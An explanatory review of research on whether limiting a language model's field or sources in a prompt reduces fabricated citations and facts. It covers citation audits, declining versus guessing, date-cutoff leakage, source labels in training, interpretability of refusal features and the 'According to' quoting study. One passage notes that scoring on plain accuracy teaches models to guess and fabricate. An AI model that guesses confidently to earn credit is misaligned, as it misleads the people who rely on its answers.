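# Do limits on field and sources in a prompt reduce fabrication by language models?

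## What does it mean to limit a model's field or sources, and what counts as fabrication?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its output is usually fluent and often correct. But it can also write fluent falsehoods, such as a citation to an article that nobody wrote or a date for an event that never happened. Researchers mostly call this hallucination. Many people try to prevent it by telling the model in the prompt (the text they give it to respond to) to stick to one subject or to certain sources.

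Suppose someone wants to know whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people, and wants references. The request could take any of these forms:

1. "Do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people? Give references."
2. "Answer as a question of geriatric medicine: do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people? Give references."
3. "According to the Cochrane Library, do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people?"
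4. "Do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people? Cite only peer-reviewed journal articles."
5. "Using only the report pasted below, say whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people."

Every version after the plain one contains a constraint, which is an instruction that limits the field, sources, dates or wording the model may use. "Answer as a question of geriatric medicine" is a field constraint because it limits the subject. Source constraints limit where the content may come from. Examples include naming the Cochrane Library (a collection of reviews of medical evidence), asking for peer-reviewed articles, pointing to a pasted report, and giving a date range such as "published since 2020". Some users also ask for technical vocabulary, hoping to get more expert content.

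These instructions differ greatly in how much they rule out. The field constraint rules out almost nothing here, since the question is already about geriatric medicine. Requiring peer-reviewed sources still allows millions of articles, while restricting the model to the pasted report allows only one document.

Researchers have tested wordings very close to these. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two models for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 topics in computer science. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references from a fixed span of years. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave models a document and instructions such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context."

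### What the model can consult

A source constraint seems to send the model to a source. Whether there is any source to go to depends on the set-up.

In a closed-book setting, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Its training text may have included Cochrane reviews, newspaper summaries of them and other people's remarks about them, but the model can't consult the Cochrane Library itself. Adding "According to the Cochrane Library" to the prompt may change which answer is most likely, and it may also produce an answer that only sounds like a Cochrane review.

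With supplied text, the user places documents in the prompt and the model answers from those. An instruction like "using only the report below" then refers to text in the prompt, and a reader can compare the answer with the report line by line. Developers commonly recommend this arrangement. The model still has what it learned in training, however, so material from memory can slip into the answer. The instruction also has to match the document. If a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks what the Cochrane Library concluded, the user is relying on the model's memory for anything the article leaves out.

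A search-enabled model can look up web pages or databases while it answers. In the tests that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues ran, the model issued a query and the software added the results to the text the model was working from. Search therefore works like supplied text, except that the model's queries select the text. With search, "According to the Cochrane Library" can lead to an actual Cochrane page, if the search finds the right one and the model reports it correctly.

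Performance in one of these settings is a poor guide to performance in another. Cheng and colleagues scored models of late 2025 separately on closed-book questions, on questions that need a search, and on keeping to a supplied document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as the newer Gemini 3 Pro at keeping to a document (69.9% against 69.0%) but far worse on closed-book questions (30.7% against 76.4%). OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on closed-book questions, which was strong for its time, but only 36.2% on keeping to a document. The three tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores on two of them means little. But the models' ranking also changes between tests, which is a reason to be wary when someone cites a success with supplied text as evidence that the same kind of instruction works closed-book.

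### Fabrication, distortion and unsupported claims

"Hallucination" covers errors that a constraint may affect quite differently, so it helps to have separate names for them.

Fabrication is content presented as fact that corresponds to nothing real. One model in Niimi's experiment recommended a nonexistent paper, "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", by Zhang, Wang and Liu, and gave volume and page numbers for it in the journal *IEEE Access*. Fabrication can occur in any kind of content. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters supposedly wiped out in 1885.

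Distortion means reporting a real item with altered details. For example, the paper on Autoformer, a forecasting method, appeared in 2021 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A model told to recommend journal articles gave the correct title, authors and year, but placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and made up an issue number and pages. A reader who searched for the title would find a real paper and might well not check the other details.

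An unsupported claim is one, true or false, that the cited or supplied source does not back. In an example from the same taxonomy, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary contradicts it by saying that the agency rejected the vaccine. Now suppose that the article never names the vaccine, and a different summary calls it Ervebo. The name is correct, but the claim is unsupported because the name is not in the article.

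Fabrication can be hard to distinguish from distortion. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes "chimeric" references, which combine plausible and partly real details into a publication that does not exist. One has the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter counts it as fabricated, but under the definitions above it is closer to a distortion, because one can still tell which paper it came from. Studies distinguish the two differently, which probably explains part of the difference between their fabrication rates.

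The Ervebo summary also shows that an answer can be true without being faithful to the text the model was given. The reverse happens if the pasted report contains a misprint and the model repeats it. Researchers usually call these two properties factuality and faithfulness. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines factuality errors as those that diverge from known facts about the world, and faithfulness errors as those that diverge from the input or the user's instructions.

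*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, objects that this scheme conflates hallucination with factuality. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with either the input or the training data, so a statement that matched the training data but became false when the world changed is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) discusses a related proposal that factuality always needs an outside check, whereas hallucination depends on whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

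This is partly a dispute about terms, but it affects how to read the evidence on constraints. "Use only the text below" is an instruction to be faithful to that text, so if it works perfectly, the answer is exactly as reliable as the text.

### Why researchers count citations

Most studies of fabrication look at references because researchers can check whether an article exists by searching a database, whereas checking whether a paragraph about vitamin D is true takes an expert and some time. The usual measure is the existence rate, the share of generated citations that match a real publication.

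Software can do the matching, though less cleanly than one might expect. Zhao, Tang and Qian look up each citation in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and score the candidates they find with

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t, a, y and v measure, from 0 to 1, how well the title, authors, year and venue agree. A citation with a score of 0.85 or more counts as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything between as unresolved. Put the Autoformer reference through this formula. Title, authors and year are right and only the venue is wrong, so it scores about 0.95 and counts as existing. An existence rate can therefore look healthy while the references under it contain a good deal of distortion.

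The unresolved group can also include many fabricated citations. In a hand check of 100 citations, 35 were labeled unresolved. Of these, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and the other 15 stayed in doubt. Off-the-shelf checking tools make the opposite error by flagging good references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these tools on 104 references. The tool that caught the most bad references, 32 of 33, also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

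Even a perfect check that a source exists cannot show whether it supports the claim, which is the more important question. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a framework called CiteTracer that treats these as separate questions. A constraint might, for instance, push a model towards citing famous papers, which exist, for claims they do not make. The existence rate would then rise without leaving the reader better informed. Citations also show little about the rest of an answer. No index lists every drug dose or court ruling that a model might mention, so a drop in invented papers is at most indirect evidence of a drop in invented doses.

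### How common invented references are

In the largest count so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that the 2025 papers in these collections contain 146,932 invented citations.

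The figure of 146,932 is an estimate, and nobody has a list of those references. The team searched for each cited title in large databases. Even before people wrote papers with chatbots, some titles went unmatched because their formatting was garbled or no database listed the work. The team treated this earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science, law and the humanities. The annual total assumes that the August trend held until December.

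Subtracting a baseline is a sensible precaution because the tools used to check citations make errors. An earlier version of İlter's audit reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. When İlter used the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, the figure fell to 13 fabricated references in 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 original "phantoms" was fabricated. Many were real references whose identifiers the software had run together with the text that followed. The larger audit cancels such errors only if they stay constant from year to year. They could grow if authors began citing many more blog posts and other items that databases miss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues filtered out references that did not look academic, which addresses the most obvious source of such growth. They also found more unmatched references in fields where authors seem to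 use language models more.

A stricter audit found a much lower rate of fake citations. A team under Maxim Topaz at Columbia University found 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). One of those papers had 18 fake references out of 30. The team verified 97.1 million references from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, so the overall rate is about 4 in 100,000. The larger audit estimated 270 in 100,000 for PubMed Central in August 2025. The different periods explain some of this gap, and the different methods probably explain much of the rest. The smaller figure is best treated as a minimum, because Topaz's team could verify only references with a standard identifier and, according to Practical Neurology, its validation estimated how many flagged references were truly fake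 but not how many fakes it had missed.

In both audits, the rise became steep from mid-2024. Neither audit can prove that a language model produced any particular fake, and neither has a record of the authors' prompts, so they establish that the problem is real, but experiments are needed to show which prompts make it better or worse. Fabrication rates in experiments are far higher, from 19.9% to 91.4% in the studies from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that no author has yet checked the list and deleted the references that could not be found.

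### How declining changes the figures

A model can also avoid fabricating by declining, that is, by saying that it knows of no answer or no suitable source. A constraint that makes a model decline more often will lower the number of inventions even if the model's remaining answers are no better than before. Here is an invented example, with the same 100 questions put to a model with and without a constraint:

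| Invented example | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 60 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 70 | 45 |
| Fabricated answers | 30 | 15 |
| Fabrication per question asked | 30% | 15% |
| Fabrication per answer given | 30% | 25% |

The constraint halved the number of fabricated answers, from 30 to 15, but it also reduced the number of correct answers from 70 to 45. Someone promoting the constraint would cite the halving, but a reader who has an answer cares about the share of answers that are fabricated, which fell only from 30% to 25%.

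We can separate the two effects by supposing that the model had declined 40 questions at random. It would have answered the other 60 at the old error rate of 30% and fabricated 18 answers. Answering fewer questions would therefore account for 12 of the 15 fabrications that disappeared, and only the other three reflect skill at choosing which questions to decline.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, counts a declined question as zero and expresses the result per 100 questions. On that scale the unconstrained model scores 40 and the constrained one 30, so the constraint lowers the score. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, the scores would be 10 and 15, and the constrained model would do better. The constraint is worthwhile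 when a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong answer seems more likely to pass that threshold when the question is about a drug dose than when it is part of a pub quiz.

Real models show the same pattern. In the closed-book test of Cheng and colleagues, o3 answered slightly more of the questions correctly than GPT-5, 57.0% to 55.7%. But o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so GPT-5 was right more often on the questions it attempted, 64.3% to 58.2%. The contrast is greater in *KGHaluBench* (2026), where two small open models each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but one hallucinated on 30% of the questions and the other on 58.67%. The first had declined nearly a third of the questions, and the second hardly any.

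A model scored on plain accuracy gets no credit for declining to answer, so it does best by guessing, and training that rewards accuracy in the same way teaches models to guess. Some experiments on constraints do not allow the model to decline. Niimi's prompt required the model to fill in every field of every record and add no explanation, so a model that could not come up with ten suitable journal articles had to break the constraint, distort a real paper or make one up.

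## How can naming a source or field affect a model that cannot look anything up?

To follow the instruction "use only PubMed" (a database of biomedical research papers), a model that can't look anything up would have to restrict itself to what it learned from PubMed in training. Ordinary training gives the model no way to do this, because training doesn't record which document each piece of information came from. Research abstracts, newspaper articles and forum posts all change the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions.

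If many web pages in the training text contain sentences like "a Cochrane review found that...", a model can learn what people attribute to Cochrane reviews. Those attributions may be wrong, as many of the sayings attributed to Einstein are.

### Teaching a model where its knowledge came from

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a small model to remember which document its facts came from. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, gave each an identifier, and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on them. They used examples from half of the documents to teach the model to name the right document after each answer, and tested it on questions from the other half. The model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, and when its answer was correct, it named the right document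 47.3% of the time.

To get even that result, the researchers had to repeat the identifier after every sentence, or have the model recite the rest of the document before naming it. A single identifier at the start or end of each document worked poorly. The test was also easier than real use, because each fact appeared in only one document and the software stopped the model from writing identifiers that did not exist. A larger model might do much better, but ordinary web text does not carry an identifier after every sentence, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot to have learned on its own which document a fact came from.

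### Can an instruction wall off what a model has learned?

An instruction to ignore some sources might still work if the model could identify the knowledge it should leave out. Experiments with dates give some evidence of how well models do this. People who test models as forecasters often tell them to ignore everything after a certain date, because correctly predicting the 2008 financial crisis doesn't show forecasting skill if the crisis was in the model's training data.

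*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using three sets of questions whose answers differ before and after the cutoff date. Roughly, an instruction counted as a success if it moved the model towards the earlier answer.

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
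| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

In the Olympics example, the model should answer 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question does not mention the pandemic, and on questions of this kind the models mostly answered with what actually happened. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of these questions and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.2%.

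The rates depend a good deal on the set-up. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused the prompt and the questions, except those that any of the models they tested got wrong without a cutoff. GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of the questions about consequences, compared with 14.4% in the original test, though this was still its weakest category. Adding "Let's think step by step" halved its success rate to 28.6%, perhaps because the extra text mentioned the events the model was supposed to ignore.

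Asai and colleagues also built a simpler test from 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They gave the model a cutoff at or before the year of each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The right answer was no, which the model gave 72.0% of the time on average. When the prompt also made the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years, this rose to 89.5%.

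Even the 89.5% is better described as feigned ignorance than as forgetting. Suppose the cutoff is 1810 and the question is about the Battle of Waterloo. The natural way for a model to answer "no" is to use the date of the battle, 1815, which the cutoff is supposed to rule out. On this reading, the model can feign ignorance only where the question brings up the knowledge to be hidden, which would explain why the Olympics question is so much harder.

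*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a way to look for leaks without knowing what has leaked. One prompt gives a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation for May 2005, tells it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt has the same figures and cutoff but gives the current date as February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the change of date should make no difference, and repeated forecasts from the two prompts should follow the same distribution. Eliseev and Seleznev ran 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 starting dates, and none of the three open models passed the test.

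A model could also fail this test because it treats dates in the 2030s as special. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the cutoff close to the models' release, so that the instruction excluded almost nothing. Changing the date then mattered much less in most cases, so leakage is the more likely explanation. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites a finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that models often reproduced past economic figures essentially verbatim, even when told to respect a historical boundary. An apparent success is also inconclusive because, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, a model that fails to recall something when asked in one way may still have the information.

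A date is about the easiest limit for a model to follow, because text about an event often gives the year. Text about vitamin D much less often names the database that indexed the underlying study. If models use information from outside a date limit, they very probably do the same with a source limit, although these experiments do not test that directly.

### How the words can still change the answer

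Naming a source may nevertheless change the kind of text the model imitates. A model has learned to continue encyclopedia entries, forum threads, research abstracts and much else, and the wording of the prompt affects which of these its answer resembles. One can write this as

p(a | q) = Σₖ p(k | q) × p(a | q, k)

where q is the prompt, a is a possible answer (say, the correct one) and k is a type of text. On the left, p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt q. On the right, p(k | q) is the weight of type k, meaning how strongly the prompt points to text of that type, and the weights add up to 1. The last term, p(a | q, k), is the probability of answer a when the model is imitating type k. The sign Σₖ means that we add up the products for all types.

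In an invented example with only two types of text, encyclopedic text yields the right answer 80% of the time and forum text 50%. A plain prompt gives the two types weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and naming an encyclopedia changes them to 0.9 and 0.1.

- Plain prompt: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%
- Encyclopedia named: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

Accuracy rises by 15 points although the model has learned nothing new. The gain is the shift in weight (0.5) times the gap between the two types (30 points), so it is zero when both types are equally accurate. If the question is about an obscure drug trial and both types yield the right answer 5% of the time, the chance of a right answer stays at 5% whatever the weights, and the wrong answers just sound more like an encyclopedia. Naming a source can also do harm when a different source is better. Motorcycle forums, for example, probably contain better advice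 on a 1970s carburetor than any encyclopedia does.

The formula is the usual rule for averaging over cases, and it holds for any way of sorting text into types. The assumption that naming a source mainly changes the weights is doubtful. The added words are part of q, so they could also change the answer within each type, for instance by suggesting a conclusion. We can't observe these weights directly in a chatbot, so the evidence for the account is indirect.

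### Models trained with source labels

The closest evidence comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on web documents, and for the first 90% of training they put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. They trained a standard model on the same amount of text without addresses. For each of ten tests, they then made up a suitable web address, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and put it above the questions. The average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses, but only from 55.7% to 55.8% for the standard model.

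The choice of address can matter more than these averages suggest. On a test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum with a reputation for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model could not visit either site, and made-up addresses helped too, so the address seems to work as a description of the text to imitate, as the mixture account predicts.

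The standard model is probably the better comparison for most users, although developers seldom publish enough about their training data to be sure. Its scores hardly changed with a source label, but when Gao and colleagues had the models write freely, both produced less toxic text if they started from Wikipedia's address. So a source name can change the tone of a standard model's output with almost no effect on its accuracy, at least in models of this size. These models also lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, and the tests were multiple-choice. The tests show that a source label can change which answer is likely, but they don't establish whether it reduces fabrication.

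Labels also help a model learn faster, but this depends little on what the labels mean. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string during training, the average score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. Apparently the model only needed to see which documents belonged together. Results for topic labels are mixed. Gao and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from short, specific ones such as "technology leader biography", while *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a speed-up from web addresses but none from labels for topic, format or quality.

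The mixture account also assumes that a model works out the type of text from the prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this with artificial languages, where the researchers controlled each text's hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring these properties from a short prompt, and about as good with a longer one. A phrase such as "according to the Cochrane Library" therefore seems likely to help most when the rest of the prompt gives few clues to the kind of text wanted, but results from artificial languages are weak evidence about chatbots.

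### What the model has stored

The constraint fails in the obscure drug trial example because no type of text yields the answer. How often this happens depends on what the model retained from training. For references, that seems to depend mainly on how well known the paper is. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper.

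Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text. Among the model's references to real papers, those to more heavily cited papers matched the true record more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 when citations are on a logarithmic scale. According to Niimi, the model starts to shift from inventing references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 it reproduces them almost verbatim.

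The second threshold offers limited reassurance. It is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect references in a small sample, and references to some papers far above it contained errors. The 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method of supplying a model with documents it has searched for, had more than 12,000 citations. GPT-4.1 got its title right but gave the year as 2023 and named the wrong publication.

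As a paper's citations increase, the model's accuracy on its title and first author improves early, while accuracy on co-authors and the journal name starts to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year showed almost no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular, which would be a problem for anyone who asks for papers from a fixed span of years.

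In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of citation errors inside a model. They first collected 108,000 references from nine models in eight citation styles. Asking for a particular style, such as APA or Vancouver, changed the form of the references but made no significant difference to the error rate for titles, authors, years, venues or identifiers.

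The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a given detail of a reference was wrong from the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-32B. A probe trained on titles worked well for titles but was close to chance for authors or years, and the probes for other details were just as narrow. The model therefore seems to have no single internal signal that a reference is invented.

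Chen and colleagues also tried to find the neurons (individual units of the network) behind the errors. For each kind of detail, they picked between 30 and 224 neurons from about 1.8 million. The model normally got 76.3% of titles right, compared with 4.7% when they quadrupled the activity of the title neurons and 82.8% when they switched those neurons off. But switching off the year or venue neurons made years and venues slightly less accurate. Across all five kinds of detail, switching off the chosen neurons did better than switching off random ones, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). They did not try amplifying random neurons, so some of the drop in correct titles may be due to general damage to the model.

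The evidence from the probes is more convincing than the evidence from the neurons. If errors in different details arise separately, an instruction that affects one detail need not improve the rest. For example, "Cite only journal articles" could change the venue the model writes but leave the authors and pages as unreliable as before. This would fit the Autoformer reference, which has a real title but the wrong journal, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the source constraint, so the connection is a guess.

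### How a familiar name can switch off declining

A constraint could also affect whether the model answers at all. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of what determines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They studied "features", which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept. One group of features, active by default when a user asks something, pushes the model to say that it can't answer.

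When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model said basketball: features for familiar names and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" group. For Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppressed the group and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a sport for him, sometimes chess.

The same failure can occur without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large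 language model* (2025) describes the wrong answer as a misfire, in which the model recognizes a name but lacks the knowledge to answer.

Naming a well-known source may therefore be risky. "According to *The Lancet*" adds a very familiar name to a question about an obscure trial, which might make the model less likely to decline even though the name doesn't supply the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did not test the names of sources, and their explanation is incomplete even for the names of people. To get interesting effects, they had to change the features far more than normal activity does, and boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

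Some evidence suggests that wording outside the question can affect whether a model declines to answer. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told the same model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly when given no role or told it was a graduate student. The preschool role had strengthened the features for "I don't know". Anthropic presents this as a preliminary look at a single prompt, but it shows that one line of instruction can make a model decline a question it can answer.

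## Does asking for an answer "according to" a named source make it more accurate?

Weller, Marone and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran the main experiment on this wording, reported in *According to* (2023). They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." to questions for ChatGPT and other models of the time. None of the models could search, so the instruction could only affect what they produced from memory. It usually made their text share more wording with Wikipedia, but it changed ChatGPT's accuracy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

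### Measuring quotation

The team measured quotation with a figure they called QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. Software takes every run of 25 characters in the model's text, which is about five words, and checks whether it occurs in the source:

QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character sequences in Y that occur in C) ÷ (all 25-character sequences in Y)

Here Y is the model's text and C is the source, such as all of English Wikipedia. A text of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping sequences, so if 38 of them occur in Wikipedia, the score is 50%.

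Actual Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% on average. Documents from a general collection of training text scored 17.0%, presumably because they share common phrases with Wikipedia. The score misses paraphrases, and even a difference in capitalization breaks a match, so Weller and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on quotation.

A text can score high and still be false. Wikipedia contains the sentence "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar won the award a record six times", about basketball's Most Valuable Player award. If a model wrote the same sentence with Michael Jordan's name instead, the sentence would be false but would still get credit for most of its words.

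### What the instruction did to quoting and to accuracy

Three of the four question sets have short answers: TriviaQA (from trivia websites), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA (questions that take two steps of reasoning). For these, ChatGPT gave a short answer followed by an explanation. The researchers measured the accuracy of the answer and the amount of quoting in the explanation. The fourth set, ELI5, contains questions from a Reddit forum, which need answers of about a paragraph.

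The team tried eight instructions that pointed ChatGPT towards Wikipedia and three that pointed it elsewhere. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Instruction added to the question | Quoting, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
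| "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response." | 35.3 | 32.9 | 76.3 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |

The "using only" instruction produced the most quoting, and the team used it in most of their later tests. It raised accuracy by one point on Natural Questions but lowered it by 1.2 points on TriviaQA. The plain prompt "Answer according to Wikipedia." raised accuracy on both, and it was the only one of the eight prompts to do so on TriviaQA. Its one-point gain there is weak evidence, because TriviaQA's roughly 7,000 questions give each score a standard error of about half a point, and the best of eight prompts tends to look good partly by luck.

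The two "Respond by using information from" instructions differ only in the source they name, so comparing them isolates the effect of the name. Replacing Reddit with Wikipedia raised quoting on Natural Questions by 8.8 points, but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points there and 0.5 points on TriviaQA. Similarly, source labels changed the tone of Gao and colleagues' standard model but barely changed its test scores.

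Asking for a direct quote reduced accuracy the most, by 5.3 points on Natural Questions and 7.7 on TriviaQA. It also produced little quotation, as about two-thirds of the 25-character sequences in the explanations still matched nothing in Wikipedia. Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and a model trying to quote may write a sentence when the reference answer is a name. But the instruction is also worded as if someone had already found a passage, which encourages the model to make one up.

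The strongest evidence for the instruction comes from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. With the "using only" wording, its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 29.3% on Natural Questions and from 68.2% to 71.8% on TriviaQA. But the researchers did not try the Reddit version on this model, so the gain might come from having any extra instruction. The smaller open models could not produce an answer and an explanation together, so the researchers asked for the answer first and added the Wikipedia instruction only when asking for the explanation. Results from these models therefore don't show whether the instruction makes answers more accurate.

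The team also tested ChatGPT on medical questions "according to PubMed" and on US tax cases with the tax code as the source:

| Question set | Quoting, without → with source | Accuracy, without → with source |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research questions) | 54.1 → 59.6 | 48.2 → 49.6 |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 45.1 → 45.9 | 53.3 → 54.0 |
| SARA (tax cases) | 4.4 → 13.3 | 52.0 → 55.0 |

Accuracy rose each time, which is mildly encouraging. Quoting from the tax code tripled, but the model only had to decide whether a statement about each case followed from the law, and guessing would get about half of those right. On the licensing exam, the PubMed instruction also reminded the model that the question was multiple-choice, because without the reminder it failed to choose properly. Some of the 0.7-point gain might therefore come from that reminder rather than from mentioning PubMed.

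Weller and colleagues reported most of their results for other models as relative changes, with improvements of 5% to 105%. The largest was for FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, whose QUIP-Score on ELI5 rose from 14.9% to 30.6%. The technology news site The Decoder described the finding as a "5-15% increase in the accuracy of cited information", but QUIP-Score measures matching text and doesn't measure accuracy.

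### Does more quoting mean fewer hallucinations?

Weller and colleagues argued that it does, and checked by hand. They sorted answers to Natural Questions into four bands by QUIP-Score, took 50 from each and looked for hallucinations:

| QUIP-Score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | 20% |
| 25–50% | 22% |
| 50–75% | 12% |
| 75–100% | 6% |

Text that closely matches Wikipedia seems to be more reliable, but an instruction that increases matching may not make a given answer more reliable. Something else could cause both the matching and the reliability, most obviously how well known the subject is. The team counted how often the people or things in a question and its answer appeared together in a large body of training text, and found that ChatGPT quoted more when they did so often. Models also answer such questions correctly more often. A question about a famous person would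 then tend to produce an answer that quotes a lot and has few errors, whether or not the prompt mentioned Wikipedia.

The hallucination rate falls by 14 points between the lowest and highest quoting bands, whose midpoints are 75 points apart. The "using only" instruction raised quoting on Natural Questions by 4.2 points, so even if quoting itself prevents hallucination, the instruction would prevent fewer than one hallucination per 100 answers at that rate. The bands are also small, and the lowest rate comes from three hallucinated answers out of 50.

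A direct test would ask a model the same questions with and without the instruction and count the hallucinations in each set of answers. Weller and colleagues reported accuracy for both conditions, but declined questions and confident fabrications both count as wrong in that measure.

The instruction increased quoting most for well-known subjects, although fabrication is more of a danger with obscure ones. The effect also depended on the model. The smaller FLAN-T5 models quoted no more with the instruction than without it, and small OpenAI models quoted less, while the larger models in both families quoted clearly more. The largest FLAN-T5 quoted much more when asked to, but a similar model not trained on instructions hardly responded. Weller and colleagues suggested that hallucination might therefore diminish as instruction-following models grow. Their evidence is a trend in quoting, so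 it has the same gap as the hand check.

A model can quote more from a source and still answer wrongly, as one of the paper's examples shows. The small model GPT-J was asked to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, the US Forest Service mascot who says that only you can prevent forest fires. It got the slogan wrong both with and without the "according to" instruction, but with the instruction, its explanation of the wrong answer contained more text from Wikipedia.

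### Training models to quote

Training can make a model quote much more than an instruction does. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each question and scored them by QUIP-Score. They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one that quoted more. The procedure included no check of whether the answers were right.

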